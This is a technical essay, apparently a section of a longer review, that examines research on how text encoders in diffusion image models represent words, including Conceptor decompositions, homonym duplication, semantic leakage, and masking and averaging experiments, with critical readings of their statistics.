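Research on word vectors supports this idea. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that a word's embedding is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its different senses, and that these vectors can be approximately recovered. They showed this for several embedding methods used in language processing, but CLIP's input embeddings are trained differently. White and Cotterell found a similar structure in CLIP's contextual embeddings. When they removed the direction for one meaning of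 a word such as "bat" and strengthened the other, the images shifted towards the other meaning. But the encoder has already processed the word by that stage, so the result does not establish that the input embedding has the same structure.

Suppose that it does. Then one can write

w_i = Σ_k s_ik d_k

where each d_k is the direction of one sense and s_ik is its fixed strength in token i. The in-context effect becomes

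ε Σ_k s_ik (∇f(w*) · d_k)

The gradient still depends on the context, even though the strengths depend only on the token. In "bridge", f would have to respond to the direction for connections and hardly at all to the one for the hero. An affine f could not do this, because it would add the same amount of hero to every sum that contains "link". The milder reading is therefore a special case of the gradient argument and does not give each token a single fixed contribution.

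Explaining the difference by a word's multiple meanings also doesn't fit every case equally well. Chefer and colleagues describe a snake that takes its body shape from "hose" and its head and skin texture from "gecko". The snake uses one property of an ordinary garden hose, its shape, rather than a second meaning of the word, such as stockings. The camel example likewise uses a property of "cashmere" without depicting a garment. To cover these examples, the directions d_k would have to stand for visual properties as well as dictionary senses. That is plausible but less reassuring, because a reader can look up the senses of "hose" but not which of its properties a particular sum will bring out.

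If the milder reading is right and the decomposition selects an existing sense of "link", then removing the hero's direction from "link" should leave the token's effect on the bridge unchanged, while removing the connection's direction should abolish it. A synonym such as "connection" should also add a similar span. Chefer and colleagues do not report these tests, so the "link" case could reflect either the selection of an existing sense or a less orderly effect of the nonlinearity.

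### What the reconstruction scores can show

Conceptor's similarity and FID scores are evidence about the whole sum. The reconstruction could be excellent even if two elements had opposite effects, with one adding people to the scene and the other removing them. The list would then contain two prominent tokens whose effects no one could see in the images.

The scores also can't be used to choose among the many lists of coefficients that give the same w*. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the candidate tokens' input embeddings. Adding any vector z with Wz = 0 to the coefficients leaves the sum unchanged, and these vectors form a space of at least 5,000 − 1,024 = 3,976 dimensions. Many choices of z would make some coefficient negative, which Conceptor does not allow. But whenever more than 1,024 coefficients are positive, some of them can be changed slightly without changing the sum or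 any coefficient's sign.

Fifty vectors in so large a space are normally independent, so once the final 50 tokens are fixed, only one set of coefficients gives w*. A different set of 50 tokens will rarely give exactly the same vector, but the reconstruction is only approximate, and other vectors nearby may do about as well. That would help to explain why the lower half of the list changed so much between runs.

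The stability at the top of the list does not show which tokens are correct, because every run chooses among combinations in the same way. A procedure that always returned the alphabetically first combination that reconstructs the images well would also be perfectly stable.

The blend and the word may work differently inside the model for "bridge", as they may for "crane". If w_c is the input embedding of "bridge", the slopes ∇f(w*) · w_i and ∇f(w_c) · w_i could differ even if f(w*) and f(w_c) were equal, just as the ground can slope differently at two places with the same altitude. Chefer and colleagues measured the effect of "link" at w*. Adding a little of "link" directly to the embedding of "bridge" would test whether it has the same effect on the model's own concept.

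*Prompt Waywardness (2021)* documents an extreme version of this problem in language models. Its experiments trained continuous prompts, which are vectors used in place of written instructions, and translated them into text by finding the nearest tokens. For an arbitrary text, even a description of a contradictory task, it was possible to find vectors that translated to that text and still performed the original task within 2% of the best accuracy. Conceptor is less exposed to this problem because its 50 tokens and coefficients specify the pseudo-token completely, whereas the nearest tokens only approximate a vector. But people still have to interpret the name of each element, and a good score for the vector doesn't show that their interpretation is correct.

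### Reading the names in the bias table

A wrong interpretation would matter most for the elements that Chefer and colleagues present as signs of bias. The decomposition of "drinking", for example, includes "blonde", which on its own suggests a stereotype about people who drink. But a blonde is also a type of beer, and in a sum made up largely of words about drinking, the token might change the colour of the drink. "Nigerian" in the decomposition of "pastor" might affect the pastor's skin colour, the clothes or the church, or have little effect of its own.

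A token's coefficient does not determine even the direction of its effect. All coefficients in Conceptor are positive, but this means only that each token's vector is added to the sum. If f is the share of images that show a blonde person, the slope ∇f(w*) · w_i for "blonde" could still be positive, zero or negative.

The evidence is better for the four concepts whose coefficients Chefer and colleagues lowered. But for all of these except "professor", they lowered several tokens at once. For "nurse", for example, they lowered "woman", "women", "wife" and "mother" together. This supports a claim about the group, but it doesn't show how much "wife" contributes, or whether it contributes anything once "woman" is in the sum. They don't report lowering coefficients for "pastor", "journalist" or "drinking".

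Reading the names can also miss a bias. A token with a neutral name could change how often the people in the images are male or female, much as the word "salon" made pictured doctors more often female in the removal tests described earlier. Someone searching a decomposition for words about gender would overlook such a token, but measuring the slope for every element, with f as the share of women, would find it.

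### Can context make up for missing phrases?

Chefer and colleagues also see an advantage in the context effect. A phrase such as "palm tree" cannot be an element, but if the other elements can change what a token does, several single tokens can together express something that none expresses alone. They point out that Conceptor can decompose complicated prompts such as "rainbow dewdrops" and "elegance on a plate".

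This is a fair defence of the pseudo-token's expressive power, but a sum, unlike a phrase, has no order or grammar. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words, so with the same coefficients they give the same sum, which does not specify which object should be red. Context can link "palm" and "tree" because palm trees are familiar, but it cannot restore a relation that the sum has lost and that the model's training does not favour.

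The argument is weaker as a defence of the explanation. The more a decomposition relies on its elements to change one another, the less a reader learns from each element's name. For "elegance on a plate", the elements include "plating", "chef", "beauty", "dessert", "saucer" and "porcelain". "Beauty" might refer to the arrangement of the food, the pattern on the plate or a person at the table, and a reader would have to change its coefficient and look at the images to find out.

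## How often do surrounding words change what a word represents?

Chefer and colleagues gave two examples of a token whose meaning changes inside a sum, but did not count how often this happens. Counts exist for the other kind of context, the neighbouring words in a prompt.

### One word, two pictures

In an early study, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, each built around a word with two senses. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 images. Across all 17 prompts, 164 of 204 images (80%) showed both senses, which they call homonym duplication. (The paper's text mentions 216 images, but 17 prompts with 12 images each make 204.)

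The prompts were chosen to make both senses appear, so the 80% does not describe ordinary use. Only "bass" and "date" gave both senses without any added context. The other words had a default sense, and the second sense usually appeared when the prompt hinted at it. For "fan", the default was a cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" gave both the device and a sports supporter, so the context added a sense instead of selecting one. Context did select a single sense when the description was more explicit, as in "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium", which gave only the animal.

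Rassin and colleagues also found that properties pass from one object to another, which later papers call semantic leakage. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 images, and "a fish and an ingot" gave none. In ten further prompts, the noun for one object seemed to change another object. The change appeared in 92.5% of the images, against about 7% for control prompts with slightly different wording. Not every control isolates the cause, though. "A zebra and a street" gave pedestrian crossings in 10 of 12 images and "a zebra and a gravel street" gave none, but gravel streets rarely have crossings anyway, so "a horse and a street" would have been a better comparison.

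The hardest case for a token-level explanation contains no ambiguous token. DALL-E 2 drew both a crane bird and a construction crane when given "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", but not when given just "a bird and a construction site". The word "crane" appears in neither prompt, so there would be no obvious way to show this effect by scoring the words that are present.

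Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, measured duplication without trying to provoke it. They gave 171 homonyms as one-word prompts to 11 newer models, with 50 seeds each, and asked crowd workers which senses they saw. Depending on the model, only 2.9% to 7.0% of images showed two or more senses. CogView 4 had the lowest rate, but a quarter of its images showed none of the listed senses, which left fewer that could show two. They excluded about a tenth of all images because workers could not agree on them, and images with two senses may well be overrepresented in that group.

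Duplication also varied widely between words. Across the models, "heel" showed two or more senses in 59.5% of images and "diamond" in 57.4%, but "pool" in only 0.3%. Only nine words exceeded 20%. Most of the words usually produce one sense per image when they stand alone, even though they were chosen for their ambiguity.

The sense the model draws may not be the one the user wanted. "Stitch" produced a cartoon character in 63.6% of images and a sewing stitch in 18%. Similarly, "link" alone produces the video game hero. In a smaller experiment, Kaskov and colleagues started from unambiguous Russian words whose English translations are homonyms. The model Playground 2.5 drew an unintended sense in 50% of images. When a language model first expanded the Russian word into a fuller description, this fell to 22%.

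### A picture from a single token

Images made from whole prompts cannot show where the senses got mixed. *Follow the Flow*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, separates the text encoder's part from the rest. In it, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues used the replacement method mentioned earlier, with padding everywhere except at a chosen set S of positions. The image model then received

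t_i = h_i if i is in S, and t_i = p_i otherwise

Here h_i is the contextual embedding at position i in the full prompt, and p_i is the vector at the same position in a sequence of only padding. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged whether a given thing appeared in the resulting picture.

Kaplan and colleagues took 1,053 prompts of 4 to 20 words from two standard collections, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, leaving out those with misspellings, rare words or text to be written in the image. They divided the prompts into lexical items, so that "hot air balloon" counts as one item, and kept the 3,891 that were nouns, proper nouns or adjectives. They tested four models: FLUX-schnell and FLUX-dev, which use T5 as their main text encoder; SANA, which uses the language model Gemma; and SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP. The main figures are for FLUX-schnell.

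In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough to produce an image of the whole item. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens produced nothing recognisable as the item. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" represents the entire expression. T5's tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. *LENS*, a public demonstration of the method, uses the pelican example and lets visitors try their own prompts.

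A score for a single token may reflect the whole item the token belongs to. A high score for "lic" would be a score for "pelican", and no one could guess from the spelling which of the word's three tokens matters. In "T-shirt", the token that represents the item can be "T". In Gemma and CLIP, the informative token is usually the item's last one, as expected, because each position can only take in information from earlier ones. T5 shows no such pattern, and Kaplan and colleagues found only moderate or weak correlations between which token is informative and features such as how closely a token's spelling matches the whole item.

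Tokens that produce nothing on their own also seem to have little effect in the full prompt. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced them with padding in 339 prompts, nearly all the images that had matched their prompts still did. The share that matched rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, which is 21% fewer failures but a net gain of about twelve prompts.

A token may contain information about an item even if the model can't draw the item from it. The model could not draw some items from any single token, and most of these were also missing from the image when it received all of the item's tokens together. Kaplan and colleagues used T5's own decoder to generate descriptions from the vectors of such items, and 67% of the descriptions were accurate. The decoder described "tuba" as a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. The encoder had represented the tuba, but the image model could not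 turn that representation into a picture.

The 89% figure does not hold for CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, no single token could produce an image of the item for 55% of items. Images made from the end marker alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt, so the end marker, which corresponds to no word, holds much of the meaning. Conceptor's experiments used Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder is also a CLIP model, so the 89% figure comes from a different kind of system than the one Conceptor tested.

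### How much do words absorb from each other?

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether one item leaks into another by generating two images of each item, one from its vectors in the full prompt and one from the item encoded alone. They then asked the judge whether each of the prompt's other items appeared in these images. For the prompt "tree reflection in the lake", they counted a flow from "lake" to "reflection" if a lake appeared in the full-prompt image of "reflection" but not in the image of "reflection" encoded alone.

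Kaplan and colleagues found that meaning flowed from one word into another's vector in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. It flowed almost equally often from earlier to later words and from later to earlier ones, which fits T5's two-way attention. Some of this flow is expected, as when the vector for "old" in "a portrait of an old man" also produces an image of a man. After they removed pairs that belong together in this way, unintended flow remained in 6.5%. By contrast, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" held no visible trace of green, so the image model must attach the colour to the dog later.

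The judge is a weak point. Three people checked 100 of its decisions, about half of them on flow between items, and on those its accuracy was only 0.81. An error rate of 19% is larger than the effect itself. To see how much this matters, let p be the true share of pairs with flow, s the share of real flows that the judge detects, and e the share of pairs without flow that it flags by mistake. Then

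0.1065 = p·s + (1 − p)·e

Suppose the judge caught 75% of real flows (s = 0.75). With no false alarms, the true share of pairs with flow, p, would be 14%. If the judge also reported flow in 5% of the pairs that had none (e = 5%), p would be 8%, and at 10% it would be only 1%. We can't tell from the checked cases which estimate is closest, because they contained far more flow than the full set. Their accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms) imply that about 27% of them were correctly identified flows. But even if the judge had missed half of all flows and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 21%, so most pairs would still show no flow.

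However, the share of words affected can be higher than the share of pairs. There are about four pairs for every item, so a word has several chances to be affected by another. If each of the 1,699 flows had reached a different item, they would have affected 44% of the items. The real share is lower if some words are affected by several neighbours, and many of the flows are harmless, but the 89% figure is a share of pairs, not words.

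The test can also miss cases where context changes only a word's sense, because it checks whether another item from the prompt appears in the picture. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, the vector for "runway" produces a fashion runway when the prompt is "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport runway when it is "a businessman on a runway". A picture of a fashion runway need not include a businesswoman, so the test could record no flow even though "businesswoman" had changed the meaning of "runway".

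The rate of information flow between words was 11% in FLUX-dev, nearly the same as in FLUX-schnell. It was 17.45% in SANA, even though SANA's text encoder, Gemma, lets information pass only from earlier to later words. If that figure also counts each pair in both directions, the rate in the direction where flow is possible would be about 35%. How stable a word's representation is therefore depends a good deal on the encoder.

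### Pools, zebras and a repair

The flows between words that ruin a picture mostly involve words with several senses. Given "a pool by a table", FLUX-schnell draws a billiard table. The vector for "pool" produces a billiard table even on its own, but when "chair" replaces "table" in the prompt, the vector at the same position produces a swimming pool. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the image shows a zebra crossing instead of the animal. The association between a city street and a crossing outweighed the word "standing", which should have ruled out that meaning.

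Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 such failures. They started with 30 of the prompts from Rassin and colleagues, used GPT-4o to write more, had people confirm that the intended sense was clear, and kept only the prompts for which the model drew the wrong sense. For each one, they compared the ambiguous item's encoding in the full prompt with a clean encoding made with only its modifiers, such as "bats fly" without the baseball stadium. In 93% of cases, the model drew the wrong sense from the full-prompt vectors and the right one from the clean vectors, so the mistake arose in the text encoder, before the image model started.

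The 93% comes from 110 prompts that were chosen because the model failed on them and because they were designed to set a word's associations against its intended meaning. The figure locates the cause of this particular kind of failure, but it does not measure how common the failure is and is not a rate for ordinary prompts.

Knowing the cause, Kaplan and colleagues could make a simple repair. They replaced the ambiguous item's vectors in the full prompt's encoding with the clean ones and left the rest unchanged. They compared this with RAG-Diffusion, which confines each item to its own box in the image. The table gives the share of prompts whose images still showed the wrong sense.

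| Model | No repair | RAG-Diffusion | Clean vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

This is stronger evidence than the 93%, because it tests the vectors inside the whole prompt. If the station itself had made the image model draw a crossing, a clean vector for "zebra" would not have helped much. The remaining cases may come from the image model or from the other words, whose vectors the encoder still computed with the ambiguous word present.

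The repair works best when a word's default sense is the intended one. For ambiguous prompts such as "a crane in the field", Kaplan and colleagues let the user choose a sense and inserted vectors for it. The image then showed the chosen sense in 95% of cases.

They also tried the 110 prompts on Nano-Banana, a closed model from Google. Since they could not see its internal vectors, they compared each prompt with one that had a neutral cue, such as a football stadium in place of the baseball stadium. They counted a failure when only the original prompt lost the intended sense. This happened in 26% of prompts, and in 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading cue. These rates are hard to compare with those for FLUX, because the prompts were not chosen because they made Nano-Banana fail and the criterion was different. But they show that the problem is not confined to open models.

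In simple prompts about concrete things, then, most words keep their meaning, and the damaging exceptions are mostly ambiguous words. The evidence about ambiguous words comes only from the failures that Kaplan and colleagues examined, since they did not sort the 1,699 flows by ambiguity. Spingarn and colleagues found that embeddings stripped of context are enough for simpler prompts, which also suggests that most words in such prompts keep their meaning. Neither result covers everything a token-level explanation might list. Kaplan and colleagues left out relation words, whose content can be encoded in other tokens, and they did not test elements added into a single vector, such as "link" in "bridge". Still, the pattern suggests that in a decomposition or a list of word scores, "Washington", "crane" and "date" need checking in context more urgently than "giraffe" does.

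### Horses with cows' ears

Even when a word has only one meaning, other words in the prompt can change how the model draws it. In *DeLeaker*, Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that name similar-looking things. In FLUX-dev's image for "a cow and a horse in a farm", the horse's ears and mouth have some of the cow's features.

Researchers generated 4,000 images from prompts with pairs or triplets of similar animals, or triplets of fruits and vegetables. An automatic filter flagged suspicious images, and two of the researchers checked these by eye. They confirmed leakage in 23% to 35% of the generated images, depending on the type of prompt. These are rates for difficult cases, because the prompts deliberately combine look-alikes. The filter may also have missed some images with leakage. The 1,130 images in the final collection all show leakage.

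Ventura and colleagues presented a repair, DeLeaker, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It works while the image is forming. It uses early attention scores to find each animal's region, then blocks attention from the cow's region to the word "horse", as well as unusually strong attention between the two regions. It also strengthens the link between each region and its own word. On 840 images of pairs, an automatic judge found that DeLeaker improved 55.8% and made 18.8% worse. Human raters, who saw a sample based on 60 prompts, judged 67.8% improved.

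Most of the improvement came from strengthening the link between a region and its own word. Blocking attention between the words inside the image model made the results slightly worse. Ventura and colleagues conclude that leakage comes from a faulty alignment between text and image, not from weaknesses within the text or within the image. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with *Follow the Flow*, because their intervention comes after the text encoder has finished. If T5 had already mixed some cow into the vector for "horse", blocking attention between words later on would not remove it. The two papers also study different failures, and ambiguous words may go wrong mainly in the encoder while look-alikes go wrong mainly in the image model. Putting a clean vector for "horse" into the cow-and-horse prompt would test this. If the odd ears remained, the encoder would not be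 the cause.

Ventura and colleagues also argue that more complex prompts cause stronger leakage. Their evidence is that DeLeaker improved 42.4% of the images of simple pairs but 66.4% of those in which the animals interact in a particular artistic style. Their counts do not show that leakage becomes more common, since the confirmed share fell from 33% for simple pairs to 25% for complex ones. The improvement rate may reflect how severe the leakage was, or only how easily DeLeaker could fix it.

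If the look-alike failures do arise in the image model, a word's vector can be stable while its effect on the picture varies. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a complication in some newer models, which wrap the prompt in a fixed chat template before encoding it. In these models, most of the image patches' attention to text goes to the template's positions rather than the prompt's own words. The template's vectors contain little about the prompt when they leave the encoder, but they come to hold the objects' identities during generation. In such a model, the encoder's vector for "pelican" could pass every test in *Follow the Flow* while the pelican's identity still depended on the template's positions.

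## Does the image model read a meaning from the word that expresses it?

A text encoder can store part of a prompt's meaning at an unexpected position, as T5 does when only "lic" produces a pelican, and the image model may then take the meaning from there. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained the same kind of image model with different text encoders. For captions such as "red square is above blue circle", they found that the encoder largely determines whether the model takes the arrangement from "above" or from another word.

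### Two shapes on a grey background

The training set has 10,000 small images, each with a red shape, a blue shape and a caption that states the relation between them. The shapes are circles, squares and triangles, and the tests cover eight relations (four sides and four diagonals). The captions vary the wording of the relation and leave out each colour word half the time. The image models are diffusion transformers with 3 to 12 layers, modelled on PixArt, an open family of image models. Text enters them only through cross-attention, so the text vectors stay fixed while the image forms, as they do in a U-Net.

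Wang and colleagues used a frozen T5 encoder in one version. In another, they gave each token a fixed random vector and added a standard signal for its position. These vectors contain no information about meaning or neighbouring words, so the image model itself has to learn how the words combine.

The largest model with random vectors arranged the shapes correctly in 84% of images, compared with 81% for T5. Without the position signal, it did so in 21%, because a model that receives words without their order cannot distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". Its scores were then about what guessing would give. The right shapes were present in 86% of images, with the right colours in 42%, and also in the right places in 21%, so each further requirement roughly halved the score.

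Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that use the relation word. Each attention layer has several heads, which operate in parallel and have their own learned matrices for queries, keys and values. In the model with random vectors, one head passed information from the relation word to the first object's patches. It was already active at the first denoising step, when the latent is pure noise, because it compares the relation word with each patch's position and does not need a picture. For "above", its scores rise smoothly from the bottom of the canvas to the top. For "below and to the right", the map of scores is close to the sum of the maps for "below" and "right", so in this case the meanings of the parts do combine by addition.

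This head marks the area where the first object belongs. Two layers later, a second head matches the marked patches with the word for the shape, and the shape forms there. To check that the two heads work in sequence, Wang and colleagues fed the first head's output and the patch positions directly into the second head. This input was enough to make patches in the marked area attend to "square".

Removing the first head's input from the relation word cut relation accuracy from 67% (this test's baseline, lower than the overall 84%) to 33%. Removing other heads had a negligible effect. The scoring is lenient, since any position clearly higher than the other object counts as "above". By a rough calculation, random placement would be right about 30% of the time, so little of the model's ability was left. Removing the second head's input from the shape words had a smaller effect, lowering the share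 of correct shapes from 90% to 76%.

For this model, an explanation that credits "above" with the arrangement would be correct.

### The relation in another word

In the T5 version, Wang and colleagues masked one text position at a time, so that the image patches could not attend to it. Masking the relation word had little effect, but masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second lowered it by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors for the shape words, and the image model read it from those vectors.

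The masking result is not conclusive by itself, because masking "circle" also makes it harder for the model to draw a circle, and shape accuracy fell by 50% too. An image without the right objects cannot count as having them in the right arrangement, so some of the drop in relation accuracy may come from wrong or missing objects.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues approximated the contextual embedding of the second shape word as a sum of four vectors:

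v ≈ v_shape2 + v_colour2 + v_shape1 + v_relation

This sum accounts for 73% of the variance in T5's output, and the relation alone accounts for 12%. After the image model's first learned projection of the text, the relation's share rises to 21%, while the second shape's share falls from 38% to 15%. The image model evidently amplifies the part of the vector that describes the relation.

They then edited the vector for "square" in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square":

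v′ = v − v_lower left + 3 v_lower right

The circle moved to the lower right of the square, although the vectors for the words "lower left" were still in the prompt, unchanged. The shapes and colours stayed the same. This shows that the model can take the relation from "square", but not exactly how much it normally does, because the factor of three makes the edit stronger than the natural differences between prompts.

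A score for "lower left" could therefore measure two different things. Deleting the words before encoding tests whether they cause the arrangement. This would change the picture, because T5 would no longer have a relation to put into the vector for "square". Masking the words' vectors after encoding tests whether the image model gets the arrangement from those positions, and it changes almost nothing. Someone who ran only the masking test would wrongly conclude that "lower left" hardly matters.

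### One extra "the"

The training captions have no article before the shapes. When Wang and colleagues added "the" before the second shape, relation accuracy in the largest T5 model fell from 0.808 to 0.498. The objects did not get worse, and the share of images with the right colours on the right shapes rose from 0.820 to 0.894. The extra word shifted the vector for the second shape in a direction that partly overlaps with the directions for spatial relations. On average, the first object was 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide, whereas without "the" there was almost no such bias.

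A removal test on one of these prompts would therefore give "the" a large score for the arrangement. The score would be accurate, but the word's meaning would not help a reader understand why it was so high.

With random vectors, adding "the" made no such difference (0.843 before and 0.862 after). Wang and colleagues conclude that taking the relation and the object from a single contextual vector makes a model fragile. But their own CLIP version also depends mostly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, and adding "the" barely changed accuracy in the six-layer model they examined (0.814 before and 0.819 after). Storing a relation in another word's vector apparently isn't enough to cause the problem. It also matters how far an irrelevant word moves that vector, and in which direction.

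These are toy models, and some of their behaviour may come from the narrow training data. Ordinary captions use "the" constantly, so a model trained on them could learn to ignore its effect. Every caption here also relates exactly two objects, which makes it convenient to read the whole relation from the last noun. This shortcut would not be available in a long description with five objects.

Wang and colleagues ran one check on a pretrained model, PixArt-Sigma, which also uses T5. It was poor at spatial relations, and only 8 of 30 object pairs gave an accuracy worth analysing. They then masked the words of one of the most successful prompts, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found most of the spatial information in the relation word and some in the nouns. They regard this as consistent with their findings, and it does show that the information is spread over several words. But masking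 the relation word hardly affected the T5 toy model, so PixArt-Sigma looks more like the version with random vectors in this respect. One prompt isn't enough to establish which pattern is usual in large models.

### Content at positions without words

Some of a prompt's content can also end up at positions that do not correspond to any of its words. The replacement experiments in *Padding Tone* tested this on six models, using 500 prompts with ten seeds each. After the text encoder had run, one version of each prompt kept only the vectors of its own tokens, and another kept only those of the padding. The table shows the KID between the resulting images and the normal ones. KID compares two sets of images by their features, and a lower value means the sets are closer.

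| Model | Text encoder | Only prompt tokens kept | Only padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted with the image model | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In LLaMA-UNet, images generated from the padding alone were closer to the normal images than those generated from the prompt's own tokens. During training, its text encoder learned to put content into the padding, mostly into the part nearest the prompt. A list of scores for the words would therefore miss much of what determines this model's images. Most popular models have frozen encoders, which never learn to do this because their training did not involve generating images.

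FLUX's encoder is frozen too, but its padding acquires content later, through joint attention. To measure this, the experiments repeated the replacement before every attention layer and at every denoising step. Images from padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the normal images, compared with 0.91 for words alone and 0.46 for padding that had never been in contact with the prompt. The padding seems to have contained mostly the look of the scene. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", it produced a cosy style but did not match the prompt well. Words can pick up visual information in the same way, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also suggests.

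Some newer models also pass tokens from their chat template to the image model. In Qwen-Image, five of these tokens come after the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that these five tokens receive 76% of the attention from image patches to text on the short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions. On long prompts, which average 82 tokens, the share is 29%, but a template token still receives about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

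To test how much the template vectors contain about the prompt when they leave the encoder, the experimenters replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts. This usually left the image nearly unchanged, with a median similarity of 0.99 over 40 test prompts. In a few cases the object changed or disappeared, but stronger guidance mostly corrected this.

The paper's main experiment ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attend least to the prompt's words turned the apple into a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads had been copied. Starting with the heads that attend most to the words, which one would expect to determine the fruit, did not produce a banana. It pushed the image towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model generates without a prompt.

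Another experiment traced where the template tokens get information about which fruit to represent. Blocking their attention to the prompt's words left the apple intact, but when they could not attend to the image patches, it disappeared within the first two layers. Information about the apple therefore seems to pass from the word into the image, then into the template tokens, and then back into the image in later layers.

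The template tokens clearly matter in this test, but the evidence that they identify the fruit is weaker. Copying a head also replaced its queries, keys and values at the image patches, so the banana may have come from those. When the experimenters copied only the template positions, the apple was badly disrupted but no banana appeared. The experimenters accept that the prompt's words, and especially the image patches, carry part of the object's identity. In the experiments on heads and layers, they also used a model distilled to work in very few steps, and ran it for only one step.

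The large share of attention does not settle the question either, because models can work without heavily attended positions. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that suppressing the most attended position in Stable Diffusion 3 and XL did not make images match their prompts any worse, though it changed how the images looked about six times as much as masking random positions did. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, removed three heavily attended positions from FLUX.1 throughout generation. Its GenEval score fell only from 67.1 to 64.8, and its score on a benchmark of long prompts rose slightly. These models do not use a chat template, so the results do not contradict those for Qwen-Image.

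### Prompts with the context averaged out

Masking shows which positions a model uses when all of them are available. Spingarn and colleagues tested what the model needs by replacing contextual embeddings with averages over unrelated sentences. The version described earlier preserves each word's identity and position. They also tried two versions that preserve less. One averages each token over all its uses, so "housework" and "workhouse" become the same two vectors. The other averages a token only over sentences where it belongs to the same word, which distinguishes these two words but still ignores their position.

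An automated judge compared the images with normal ones. For FLUX.1 on GenEval, it rated them no worse in 53% of cases with tokens alone, 59% with whole words, and 74% with words and positions. Text encoders leave some information about position in every vector, so it remains after the averaging. Spingarn and colleagues could recover the exact position of most of 230,000 sampled tokens from their contextual embeddings.

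The full version is similar to the random vectors of Wang and colleagues, since it also identifies each word and its position and contains no information about the other words. But the performance of the models that Spingarn and colleagues tested is more surprising because, unlike Wang and colleagues' models, they had not been trained on such input. The table shows how often the judge rated the images no worse than normal ones.

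| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 68.6% | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| MSCOCO captions | 70.5% | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| DrawBench | 62.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Long, detailed prompts | 47.2% | 57.0% | 41.5% |
| Text to be written in the image (part of DrawBench) | 27% | 37% | 24% |

Results are weaker for DrawBench, which has harder prompts, and for long descriptions, where Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 do worse still. Averaging also causes a problem with written text, because it removes the change that quotation marks make to a word's contextual embedding. That change seems to be what makes the image model write the word instead of drawing what it names.

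An image judged "no worse" can still be wrong. The judge was told to declare a tie when the two images were similar and also when both were poor, so a prompt that the model fails with either kind of vector counts in favour of the averaged vectors. The cases in which the judge had a preference are more informative. For FLUX.1 on GenEval, it preferred the normal image in 26% of cases and the image made from averaged vectors in 18%, so context made little difference overall. For FLUX.2, the figures were 33% and 3%.

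GenEval's own scoring shows the same split. Without context, FLUX.1 went from 70.4 to 70.7 and Stable Diffusion 3 from 66.0 to 63.9, but FLUX.2 fell from 82.3 to 71.3. On prompts with two objects, FLUX.2 fell from 92.7 to 58.9. FLUX.2 is the newest of the three and uses a language model, Qwen3, as its text encoder. The claim that transformers need only words and their order therefore fits FLUX.1 very well and FLUX.2 much less well. Image models may rely more on context when their text encoder is stronger.

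### Why the U-Nets fail

With averaged vectors, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL almost never produced images as good as normal ones (0.2% and 4% on DrawBench). This is directly relevant to Conceptor, because Chefer and colleagues mainly explained Stable Diffusion 2.1. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the text encoder to interpret language, while diffusion transformers can interpret it themselves.

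The two groups of models also differ in their encoders, training data and age, so Spingarn and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with 30 million parameters, on 10,000 tiny images of coloured shapes. Both received captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square" through the same frozen T5 encoder. With averaged vectors, the transformer's images were no worse than normal in 67.56% of cases, compared with 26.27% for the U-Net.

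That gap is large, and the encoder cannot explain it. But the captions contain only two relations, "left of" and "right of". A model that drew the right objects and chose their sides at random would satisfy half of the captions, so it would do no worse than normal at least about half the time. The transformer may therefore have recovered much less of the relation than its 67.56% score suggests. The U-Net scored well below the level of such guessing, so it probably lost some of the objects or colours too.

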